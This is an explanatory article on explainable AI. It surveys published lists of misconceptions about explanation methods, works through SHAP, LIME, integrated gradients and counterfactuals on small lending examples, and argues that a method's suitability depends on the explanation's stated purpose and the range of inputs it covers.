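# Misconceptions and fallacies in explainable AI: why no single explanation method suits all cases

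## Explanation methods and the errors attributed to them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods for explaining how a machine-learning model behaves or why it gave a particular output. The field grew quickly in the 2010s, alongside deep learning and public worry about models in medicine, lending and criminal justice. Researchers in the field have been publishing lists of its errors for much of that time, calling them misconceptions, fallacies or myths. The lists overlap a good deal, and most of their items mean little to a reader who does not know what the methods compute.

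### Models and black boxes

A prediction model is a function that takes inputs, called features, and returns an output. A lender's model, for example, takes facts about an applicant, such as income, length of employment and existing debts, and returns a score. In most current machine learning, a training procedure produces the rule connecting inputs to output, rather than a person writing it. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases well.

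A simple scoring formula may have five parameters, while a large neural network has millions or billions. An engineer with access can print out all of them and still not learn why a particular applicant scored low, which is why such a model is usually called a black box. Sometimes the term instead means that the owner keeps the model secret.

Explanations differ in how much of a model's behaviour they cover. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as one applicant's score, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across a population of inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that a feature that matters a great deal to a model overall may not matter near one particular case, and vice versa.

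Explanations also differ in origin. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate procedure after training, without simplifying the model. The alternative is to build a model that a person can read directly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that people explain their own decisions post hoc: nobody can inspect the workings of a brain, and the process that makes a decision may be separate from the process that explains it. Post-hoc explanation does not reduce predictive accuracy, but somebody has to check the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches the part of the model's behavior it is meant to describe.

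### What the main methods compute

Several of the methods produce a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divide up or measure the features' influence on one output. The simplest numbers to use are gradients. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the model's output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned gradients into saliency maps. For one image and one class of object, they computed the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel and displayed the absolute values as a picture. The score is most sensitive to small changes in the brightest pixels.

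A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature model that rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient credits x with nothing, although x is the only feature there is and the output has gone from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline (a reference input, such as an all-black image), moves in a straight line to the actual input, and accumulates the slope along the way:

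IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x the input, b the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions add up exactly to F(x) − F(b). In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, x receives the full attribution of 1.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a model, the calculation begins with the average output over a population, reveals the features of the case one at a time, and records how far the expected output moves at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the features can be revealed. With n features, and v(S) for the expected output once the features in the set S are known, the formula is:

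φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values. SHAP's standing rests partly on the paper's theorem that, among attributions that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the numbers and the starting average sum to the output; an absent feature gets zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, the feature's number does not fall. The theorem assumes a rule for what the output would be when features are unknown. Calculating the values exactly requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets, so software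 usually approximates them, often by treating the features as independent.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values share the adding-up property, but they can still give different numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both inputs are 0 at the baseline and the case to be explained has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients follow the straight line from the baseline to this case. Since x₁ is the smaller input all along that line, it gets the whole change of 1. The Shapley calculation raises one input at a time and averages over the two possible orders. The output changes only when the second input is raised, so each input gets 1/2 on average. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, called the preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

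LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates a model's behaviour around a single case with a short linear formula. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits the formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME alters text by deleting words and images by greying out patches. In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

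Permutation importance is a global method that measures how much a model's accuracy drops when an analyst shuffles one feature's values, such as incomes, among all the cases. A partial dependence plot is also global, but it shows the model's average output instead of its accuracy. The analyst sets one feature to the same value for every case, averages the model's outputs, repeats this for other values, and plots the averages.

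A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output, for example "the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed 3,000 less". It resembles recourse, which means actions a person could take to get a better decision, but a counterfactual can include changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

A smaller group of researchers uses mathematical logic instead of sampling and averaging. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, defines an explanation of a decision as a minimal sufficient set of features. The present values of these features guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. Its counterpart, a minimal contrastive set, is a minimal set of features that can change the output if they vary while the others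 stay fixed. Computing these sets is practical for decision trees and several other families of model, but still difficult for large neural networks.

An inherently interpretable model is kept simple enough for a person to read its decision rule directly, such as a short decision tree or a one-page points table. In principle, it needs no separate explanation method.

Language models, which generate text one piece at a time, have their own kinds of explanation. In stated reasoning, the user asks the model to set out the steps that led to its answer. The model responds with more generated text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that this text matches the computation that produced the answer. Lipton had raised this concern about an older system, in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model, trained on explanations by human players, put the choices into words. In analysis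 of internal parts, researchers measure or alter the intermediate numbers inside the network to find out which components carry a piece of information or change the answer. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability.

### One applicant and several correct reports

A small model can show how much these methods differ in what they measure. Suppose a lender's score is J × D, where J is 1 for a person with a steady job, D is 1 for a person with no debt, and each is 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common. Only people with a steady job and no debt score 1. The applicant has J = 0 and D = 0, so scores 0.

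The Shapley values start from the average score, (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/4. If either J or D is known to be 0, the product is 0 whatever the other is, so the expected score is 0.

| Order of revealing | Expected score at each step | Change credited to J | Change credited to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, then D | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| D, then J | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Average of the two | | −1/8 | −1/8 |

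The two values sum to −1/4, which is exactly the gap between this applicant's 0 and the average of 1/4.

Changing either feature alone leaves the score at 0. With a job and the same debt, it is 1 × 0 = 0, and with no debt but still no job, it is 0 × 1 = 0. The smallest counterfactual changes both features, which gives 1 × 1 = 1. An applicant who read −1/8 as the penalty for being out of work, and then found a job, would still score 0.

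If J and D could take values between 0 and 1, a saliency map would be blank here, because the slope with respect to J would be D, the slope with respect to D would be J, and both are 0. Integrated gradients with the successful applicant (1, 1) as baseline give −1/2 to each feature, because the score falls by 1 and the features have symmetrical roles. The partial dependence plot for J rises from 0 to 1/2, because if everybody had a job, the half without debt would score 1. Permutation importance requires real outcomes for comparison. If those follow the formula perfectly, shuffling J makes the model wrong for a quarter of people, because half have D = 1 and half of those get a J different from their own. Shuffling D has the same effect. In Marques-Silva's terms, J = 0 alone is sufficient for the score of 0, and so is D = 0, while the only contrastive set contains both.

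LIME's result depends on a setting that controls how much weight the fit gives to combinations that differ from the applicant's. Suppose the fit uses all four combinations and multiplies a combination's weight by a number r between 0 and 1 for each feature that differs from the applicant's. The fitted slope for each feature is then r/(1 + r). The slope is close to 0 when r is close to 0 and only the applicant's nearest neighbours count, and it approaches 1/2 as r approaches 1 and all the combinations count about equally.

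These reports are all correct, but they describe different quantities. The −1/8 is a share of the distance from the average applicant. The zeros are the effect of one change made alone, the pair is the smallest edit that reaches a different score, and the 1/2 on the partial dependence plot is an average over people who mostly do not resemble this applicant. Quoting any of these numbers accurately therefore requires naming the quantity it describes.

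### Lipton's complaint and the lists that followed

Lipton's 2016 paper argued that researchers were calling models interpretable without defining the term, and that their reasons for wanting interpretability differed. These reasons were trust, clues about causes, confidence that a model will carry over to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. Some of them have more than one meaning. For example, a person might trust a crime-forecasting model to predict accurately but not to correct for racial bias in the data behind it. Lipton argued that all these reasons reflect a gap between what training optimises, which is predictive accuracy on test data, and what people care about once the model is in use.

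Lipton distinguished three different properties that are said to make a model interpretable: a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, each part has an intuitive meaning, and the training procedure is well understood. A linear formula with thousands of terms lacks the first property, and a compact neural network might do better. Lipton concluded that any claim of interpretability should specify a definition, and that a paper offering post-hoc explanations should state an objective and give evidence of meeting it.

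A year later, Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, considered the people for whom researchers said they were building explanation methods. The title is a common claim about clinicians who refuse a diagnosis without reasons. Lipton wrote that few of those who repeated it had asked doctors what exactly they would not accept. He used lending as his test. If the public wants the decision-maker to understand what a loan is, no explanation method can help, because an ordinary prediction model has no understanding of loans for an explanation to show. He was equally critical of sceptics who say that human decisions are inexplicable too, since they all still ask other people for their reasons. In both papers, Lipton relies on his own reading of the literature and what he calls subjective experience, and he does not count how many papers fail his test.

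The later lists are more specific. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, name eight misconceptions, starting partly from the missing problem formulation that Lipton identified. Biecek and Samek (2024) name five fallacies in *Position*, which argues that explanations should be used more to question models than to justify them. Marques-Silva names three myths. Each entry in the table is a belief that the list rejects. The numbers come from the original lists, but Biecek and Samek do not number theirs. "Model-agnostic" methods, such as LIME, use only the model's inputs and outputs.

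| Subject | Freiesleben and König: misconceptions | Biecek and Samek: fallacies | Marques-Silva: myths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1. Explanation methods are purpose-free | | |
| A best method | 2. One technique can serve every case | A single best method exists and only needs finding | |
| Ground truth | 3. Benchmarks do not need one | A "true explanation" exists for methods to approximate | |
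| Users and trust | 4. People should get explanations they find intuitive | Explanations should aim at users and raise their trust | |
| Human concepts | 5. Deep networks learn them by accident | | |
| Human studies | 6. Every XAI paper needs them | A user study is the ultimate validation | |
| Errors in the methods | 7. XAI methods can be wrong | | 2. Model-agnostic methods find sufficient reasons; 3. Shapley values rank features correctly |
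| Inputs unlike the data | 8. Probing a model there is unproblematic | | |
| Readable models | | Models are either interpretable or black boxes | 1. Some kinds of model are interpretable by nature |

The first two lists agree most closely in rejecting the belief in a best method and in their view of human studies. Freiesleben and König reject a best method because people bring different goals to an explanation, while Biecek and Samek do so because the methods measure different things. Both pairs object to requiring a human study for every new method, but not to human studies themselves. Their entries on ground truth are mostly compatible, though they look opposed. Freiesleben and König complain that researchers rank methods with no agreed right answer. Biecek and Samek criticize researchers who assume a right answer, such as a doctor's outline of a tumour, and mark an explanation down for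 departing from it when the model may have relied on other parts of the image.

Biecek and Samek, like Marques-Silva, reject the idea that decision trees are self-explanatory. Biecek and Samek treat interpretability as a matter of degree that depends largely on a model's size. Marques-Silva equates it with explanations that contain no superfluous features, and objects that the path through a tree often contains some. Freiesleben and König do not list this idea as a misconception, and they name the case for inherently interpretable models among the work that guided their own view.

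Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the methods themselves can be wrong. Freiesleben and König say they cannot, because each method describes a particular aspect of the model and mistakes arise when people interpret that description. Marques-Silva says that feature sets from model-agnostic methods are often incorrect and that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. The criticism of Shapley values depends on whether minimal sufficient sets are the right standard for deciding which features matter. The lending example does not settle the disagreement, since both features belong to a sufficient set and have nonzero Shapley values.

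The lists also differ on what explanations are for. Marques-Silva treats building trust as a central aim and criticizes the popular methods for undermining it. Freiesleben and König consider this a questionable goal, because an explanation should enable a person to decide whether trust is deserved. Biecek and Samek see building trust as one motive among several and think it gets too much attention.

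The lists rest on different kinds of support. Marques-Silva offers proofs, worked counterexamples and experiments, all supporting the formal approach he works on. Freiesleben and König draw on their experience of workshops and conferences and decline on principle to name papers that contain the errors, so readers cannot tell from their account how common each misconception is. Biecek and Samek also argue for a position, but they review recent surveys of the field and find that most focus on lay users and their trust, and few on the developers who need to find a model's faults.

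*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds another list of assumptions behind the field. One of them, that AI systems reason in ways similar to people, is close to the fifth misconception in the table. Freiesleben and König consider the purpose-free explanation the most important of their eight errors because, they argue, fixing a method's purpose would also settle how to build it, when to use it and how to judge it.

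## Explanations without a stated purpose

Freiesleben and König define a purpose as a goal people have in mind when they ask for an explanation. Examples include getting a loan on the next application and finding a fault in the lender's model. A question is what a person needs to know to reach that goal, and the audience is whoever has to use the answer.

Purpose, question and audience can vary separately. A rejected applicant and the lender's engineer may both ask which entries on the form lowered the score, but the applicant wants to reapply and the engineer is looking for a data error. One purpose can also raise several questions. An answer that suits one audience may be useless to another. Most applicants, for example, cannot work with a table of 500 numbers, though an engineer can.

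A clear question also specifies what needs explaining, which philosophers call the explanandum. Freiesleben and König think much of the confusion in the field comes from leaving it unspecified. For example, "Why did this applicant get a low score?" is about the model's output, while "Why do people like this applicant miss payments?" is about the world, which the model may represent incorrectly.

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) give a reason for including the audience. They argue that a cause can operate without anybody knowing about it, but an explanation concerns what somebody knows, so it depends on context.

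### The argument from purposes

The case for naming a purpose before judging a method has three premises:

1. Each explanation method computes a fixed quantity.
2. People who audit a model, debug it, contest a decision, seek recourse or want to learn about the world need different quantities.
3. Some of these needs conflict.

The conclusion is that nobody can call a method adequate before naming the purpose it should serve.

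Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, defend the claim about fixed quantities by arguing that an explanation method reduces a model to a few numbers, just as the mean or the median reduces a long list of incomes to one. They write the method as a map F(f, D, x) from a model f, a distribution of inputs D and the case at hand x to a short list of numbers. SHAP, LIME and gradients fit this definition, as do error rates and fairness measures, which people do not usually call explanations.

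The quantity a method computes depends on the settings the user chooses. In the lending example, LIME's slopes ranged from near 0 to near 1/2 depending on one weighting. Bordt and colleagues also point out that researchers studying a network's internal parts tend to look for a statistic that reveals something about one particular model, rather than apply one statistic to every model. Once they find it, they still have to say which question it answers.

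Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. They think counterfactual explanations pass this test, because they state what would need to change to get a different output. They think feature attributions fail it, because methods that are all meant to show which features are "important" return different numbers. They contrast this with computability, for which mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several definitions that turned out to be equivalent. Another way to defend a definition is to list the properties it must have and prove that only one formula has them. Lundberg and Lee's theorem about Shapley values does this, but it will only persuade a reader who agrees that their properties capture what "important" means.

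The easiest way to check the claim that people need different quantities is to write down one question for each purpose, as the table does for a lender's model.

| Purpose | A question it raises | A quantity that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Does the model wrongly reject one group more often than another? | The rate of wrong rejections in each group |
| Debugging | Does the model rely on a field it should ignore? | The change in outputs when only that field changes |
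| Contesting a decision | Would a younger person with the same record have got the loan? | The output for this applicant with only age changed |
| Recourse | What could this applicant do to get the loan? | The smallest feasible change that leads to approval |
| Learning about the world | Do people with steady jobs repay more often? | A repayment rate among real borrowers, which the model can only help to estimate |

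The difficulty remains even when the model itself is readable. Bordt and colleagues consider generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. The curves show how the prediction would change if an input changed, but determining whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use requires a separate fairness measure.

The argument also depends on an explanation being much simpler than the model. The lender's score J × D has only four possible inputs, so a table of the four scores would show exactly how the model responds to them. Nobody could read such a table for a model with 50 features. Freiesleben and König accept that a simple explanation of a complex model must leave something out, which is why they want several methods.

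Some judgements can be made without a stated purpose. A programmer can check whether software computes Shapley values correctly without knowing who will read them. Freiesleben and König also allow direct comparisons of speed and accuracy between methods that estimate the same quantity.

### Age in a counterfactual explanation

Freiesleben and König's main example of conflicting needs is the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues originally proposed for understanding, contesting and recourse. Freiesleben and König argue that a counterfactual for recourse must leave out age, because nobody can become younger, but one for contesting the decision may include it, because age discrimination could be a good reason to object.

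For example, suppose a lender scores applicants by taking their annual income in thousands and subtracting 2 for every year of age above 50, then approves anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant of 58 who earns 44,000 scores 44 − 16 = 28. Earning 12,000 more or being six years younger would raise the score to 40. If a search for the smallest change that leads to approval treats one year as equal to 1,000 of income, it returns the age: the lender would have approved the applicant at 52. The applicant can't act on this, but it is useful evidence for a complaint. If the search isn't allowed to change age, it returns the extra 12,000 of income, which doesn't show the applicant that age affected the decision.

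The two purposes therefore need different messages, but the same method can produce both, and the lender could send both. Freiesleben and König say that a change of purpose may require anything from an extra constraint to an entirely different technique, and the age example illustrates only the extra constraint. Someone still has to know the purpose to decide whether to hold age fixed.

Including age does not guarantee that a counterfactual will expose discrimination. If the lender's formula used years since leaving school instead of age, it could disadvantage older people without age appearing in any counterfactual. A counterfactual also describes only one person's case, so a complaint about a general pattern needs a comparison between groups. Freiesleben and König doubt that counterfactuals are the right tool for understanding the model, because they reveal so little. In this case, the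 applicant would not learn from either message that the deductions start at 50.

### What an explanation is worth for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define an explanation's purpose mathematically. They ask researchers to specify a decision task, which consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, a score for each action in each state, and the prior probability of each state. They measure the value of a piece of information by how much it raises the best average score a decision-maker can achieve.

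One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores a constant ε between 0 and 1. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy when the probability of disease is above ε. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease, and a test sorts patients into two equal groups with risks of 70% and 10%. With ε = 0.5, the doctor should skip every biopsy without the test, which scores 0.5. With the test, the doctor orders biopsies only for the high-risk group and averages (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, an improvement of 0.1. With ε = 0.8, the doctor should skip every biopsy with or without the test, so the test doesn't improve the score.

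Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated only from the input and the prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both, because the reasoner could work out anything the explanation contains. Such an explanation can still help people, who often fail to use all the information in front of them, but how much it helps depends on the task and on how well people already do it without the explanation.

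Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. When people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. They attribute this weak result to the explanations adding almost nothing to what people's own judgements already contained. The two experiments used different explanations as well as different tasks, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the task alone. In the hotel experiment, heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy by 7 points, with a confidence interval that overlapped LIME's, so much of LIME's benefit may have had little to do with which words it highlighted.

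Jessica Hullman presented the argument in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* on a statistics blog, where some readers objected that better decisions are not the only reason to want explanations. One pointed out that a radiologist responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use an opaque tool, even an accurate one, because they cannot review its reasons. Another imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the physics department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. The commenter thought the counsellor should give the explanation even if it led to more regret.

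The conflict is sharper in the physics case than in the age example. The lender can avoid it by sending two messages, but in the physics case the same explanation respects the student's right to decide for herself and worsens the outcome the system is supposed to improve. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanation should cover cases where researchers may have specified the wrong decision problem. But both readers were describing purposes, so their objections count against treating decision quality as the only purpose, not against stating a purpose.

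### Developers and affected people

Biecek and Samek sort the purposes of explanations into two cultures. RED XAI covers research on data, exploring models and debugging them. It serves developers and researchers, who use explanations mostly during training and can handle complex ones as long as they are faithful. BLUE XAI covers responsibility, legal issues, trust and ethics. It serves customers and patients, who receive explanations once the model is in use and need them to be simple. The names also allude to computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it.

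One example is a hypothetical model that estimates the risk of dying from Covid-19, which health authorities could use to decide who gets vaccinated first. Patients and doctors want to know whether they can trust it. Developers want to find its faults, and researchers want to know what it has learned about a new disease.

Biecek and Samek know that other authors list many more groups, but think longer lists are hard to remember and apply. They accept that some cases will fit neither culture. They suggest the term "Purple XAI" for methods that both audiences use, such as SHAP, and "Yellow XAI" for work on benchmarks and frameworks with no defined audience.

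Two groups are enough for Biecek and Samek's main point, that the field has neglected developers, but not for deciding what to compute. The applicant who wants a loan and the applicant who wants to complain about age discrimination both belong to BLUE XAI, yet they need different counterfactuals. Auditors are hard to place because Biecek and Samek list auditing among the tasks of RED XAI's experts but put legal and ethical issues under BLUE. A radiologist is a user with expert knowledge, and they say that an explanation may benefit a radiologist, a lay user and a developer in completely different ways.

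### Knowledge for its own sake, and methods before theory

Freiesleben and König argue that explanation methods need a stated purpose, even though scientists study many things without a practical use in mind. Their reason is that explainable AI has no accepted definition of explainability, and until it has one, only a purpose can connect a method to the real world. They advise researchers to discard a method if they cannot think of any context in which it would help someone.

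This reply is too strict if it excludes curiosity. Wanting to know how a network adds two numbers is a goal, so it meets Freiesleben and König's definition of a purpose. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, accept this. They criticize methods presented as useful to particular people, but exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. Such research still needs a definite question, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the answer was wrong.

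Another objection is that useful methods often come before theory. Deep learning advanced through trial and error, and its theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had measurable improvements in prediction as a clear sign of progress, and that explainability research has no equivalent. They expect that more methods without clearer goals will add to the confusion, though they are not asking researchers to stop developing them.

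A stated purpose can provide the missing measure without any general theory. A team building a debugging tool can count how many faults developers find with and without it, without first defining "explanation". LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers in much this way. The objection therefore has some merit against requiring formal definitions, but little against requiring a stated purpose.

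### What researchers publish and practitioners choose

Moshkovitz and colleagues support their position with two surveys. For the first, they searched abstracts from three major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable". They describe the sample as papers from 2023–2024, although it includes ICLR 2025. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers mainly about explainability, which left 617, and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. The model classified 77% as mainly proposing a new method. Only 11% claimed to define interpretability or explainability mathematically, and 11% claimed to include a user study.

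The researchers compared the language model's answers with their own for 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question, and 88% matched. With so few pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and the check provides almost no information about agreement on any single question. The pattern was similar for papers from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference in 2025, except that nearly 20% of those papers included user studies. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

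These percentages do not show how many papers lack a purpose. A paper can state its method's purpose without defining explainability mathematically, and 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as finding errors in a model. There is also no comparison with other areas of machine learning, where new methods may be just as dominant. Only a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanations, the target of the criticism, while about half were mainly about models that are interpretable by construction.

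The second survey, by Moshkovitz and colleagues, is more relevant to purpose. It asked 34 researchers and practitioners, all of whom had used post-hoc methods, about a recent project, and let them choose several answers to each question. When asked why they had picked their method, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% said it was popular, and 29% said it had rigorous research behind it. The 24 people who had used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Of the 34, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not checked whether their explanations were correct or had assumed they were because they matched expectations.

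The reported reasons for choosing a method did not include its suitability for the question, so we cannot tell from the survey how many people chose on that basis. The respondents did have purposes: 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% to increase trust, and 53% to debug or improve a model. Half had aimed their explanations at experts in fields other than machine learning, a group that fits neither of Biecek and Samek's cultures well.

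Most respondents were also satisfied, with 76% saying the method had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part, and that some practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The sample was small, and 71% of it came from universities, so it is weak evidence about practice in companies.

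### Three histories of rise and doubt

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes a pattern that explanation methods tend to follow when they aren't designed for a particular task. Researchers first present the method in a simple setting, without guarantees that matter for real use. Different tests then reveal serious limitations. Further tests give conflicting results, and in the end nobody can say which version of the method suits which task.

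Her oldest case is the saliency map. Researchers developed many variants and compared them mainly by eye. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested several of them on networks with random parameters and on networks trained on random labels. Only two methods fully passed, and most of the others produced maps much like those for normally trained networks. Yona and Greenfeld later argued that a failure may come from the combination of network and task, so it does not prove that the method ignores the model in general.

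The second case is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives each word a weight. Many researchers read a large weight as a sign that the word is important. In 2019 Jain and Wallace reported that the weights did not consistently match other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed those tests the same year, and other researchers found that whether the weights indicate importance depended on the language task.

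Chaszczewicz's third case concerns networks that process graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Researchers tested explanation methods on artificial graphs containing a planted pattern, and scored each method by whether it found the pattern. Faber and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network can sometimes give the right answer without using the pattern, so a method that doesn't point to the pattern may be correct. SubgraphX, a method designed for graphs, performed best in some later comparisons, and simple gradients performed best in others.

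Chaszczewicz chose these cases to illustrate a pattern and did not survey the field, so they do not show how often the pattern occurs. Early enthusiasm followed by criticism is also common in science. Better evidence against methods meant for every task is that the best-performing method changes from one comparison to another. Chaszczewicz concludes that researchers should develop a method for one real task and test it on that task.

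Some of her examples suggest that naming the task may not be enough. Amara and colleagues drew up a decision tree that recommended a graph method for each combination of explanation type and measure of success. On a new dataset, the best method was one the tree never recommended. Two studies of credit-card fraud detection, by Jesus and colleagues and by Amarasinghe and colleagues, used the same task and recruited the same group of experts. The first found that explanations improved results, while the second, with a slightly different setup, found no significant difference.

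## Why no method is accurate over every range of inputs

An explanation's purpose often implies the range of inputs it must cover. An applicant who might earn a little more next year needs to know how the lender's model responds to slightly higher incomes, while an auditor needs to know how it responds to all applicants. A simple explanation that is accurate over the small range can be badly wrong over the large one. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved a theorem to this effect in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, using a framework that covers eight popular methods.

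### Eight methods in one formula

In this framework, an explanation is the simple model that best imitates the complex one over a chosen neighbourhood, meaning a collection of altered versions of the case at hand. Han and colleagues call this local function approximation and write it as:

g* = arg min over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

Here f is the complex model, x₀ is the case to be explained, and G is the set of simple models g allowed as explanations. A random disturbance ξ is added to the features of x₀ or multiplied by them to produce an altered input. Z is the probability distribution of ξ, so it determines how much each altered input counts. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f on one altered input, E averages this loss over the disturbances, and "arg min" picks the g with the lowest average. A loss is valid only if the average is zero exactly when f and g agree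 on every altered input.

In all eight methods, g is a linear formula and its coefficients are the attribution. Of the five methods not yet described, C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds continuous noise to the features, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear formula.

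| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | The case plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | The case plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradients | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | The case multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | The same, with the number close to 1 | Gradient matching |
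| LIME | Features switched off at random, favouring copies close to the case | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off at random, with weights that produce Shapley values | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Squared error |

Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, while gradient matching compares their slopes and so cannot detect a constant gap between the outputs. With gradient matching, the formula produces SmoothGrad. The mean of a list of numbers has the smallest average squared distance from them, so matching one set of coefficients to the slopes at many noisy copies of x₀ gives the mean slope, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise shrinks, the mean slope approaches the slope at x₀, which is the plain gradient.

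Some of the methods fit the framework loosely. The inputs to LIME's linear formula are on/off switches, even when the model's inputs are incomes and ages. Han and colleagues concede that fitting the formula to the model is not true function approximation, because the two functions have different inputs. In Occlusion, the formula approximates the fall in the model's output when a feature is removed, rather than the output itself.

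Several popular image methods fall outside the framework. Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and Grad-CAM because earlier theoretical work found that their attributions can be independent of the model. They exclude DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation because these can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Methods that discard the sign of the gradient, such as Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps, also fail because they cannot recover a negative coefficient. The framework covers only local attributions, so it leaves out counterfactual explanations, permutation importance and partial dependence plots.

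Choosing a neighbourhood doesn't guarantee a good fit inside it. Software usually fits g to a limited sample of altered inputs, and g may fit those well but fit others from the same neighbourhood poorly. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) analysed this risk for explanations fitted to a shared sample of data. Han and colleagues recommend testing the fit on altered inputs held back from the fitting, as is usual in machine learning. They know of no LIME software that does this.

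### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the complex model is f(x) = x², the possible inputs run from −1 to 3, and the case to be explained is x = 1. The explanation must be a straight line, and the loss is the absolute difference between the line and the curve. The tangent at 1 is 2x − 1, and its error at any x is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)². Between 0.9 and 1.1 the error is at most 0.01, but at x = 3 the tangent gives 5 while the model gives 9, an error of 4.

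Other ranges call for other lines. The table gives each line's largest error over three ranges.

| Line | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 | 0.01 | 4 | 4 |
| 4x − 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 2x + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The line 2x + 1 has the smallest possible worst-case error over the whole interval, but it is still off by 2 at both ends and at x = 1, the input being explained. For someone interested only in increases in x from 1 to 3, the best line is 4x − 3.5. Its slope is 4, twice the slope of the tangent, so the attribution for x depends on the range.

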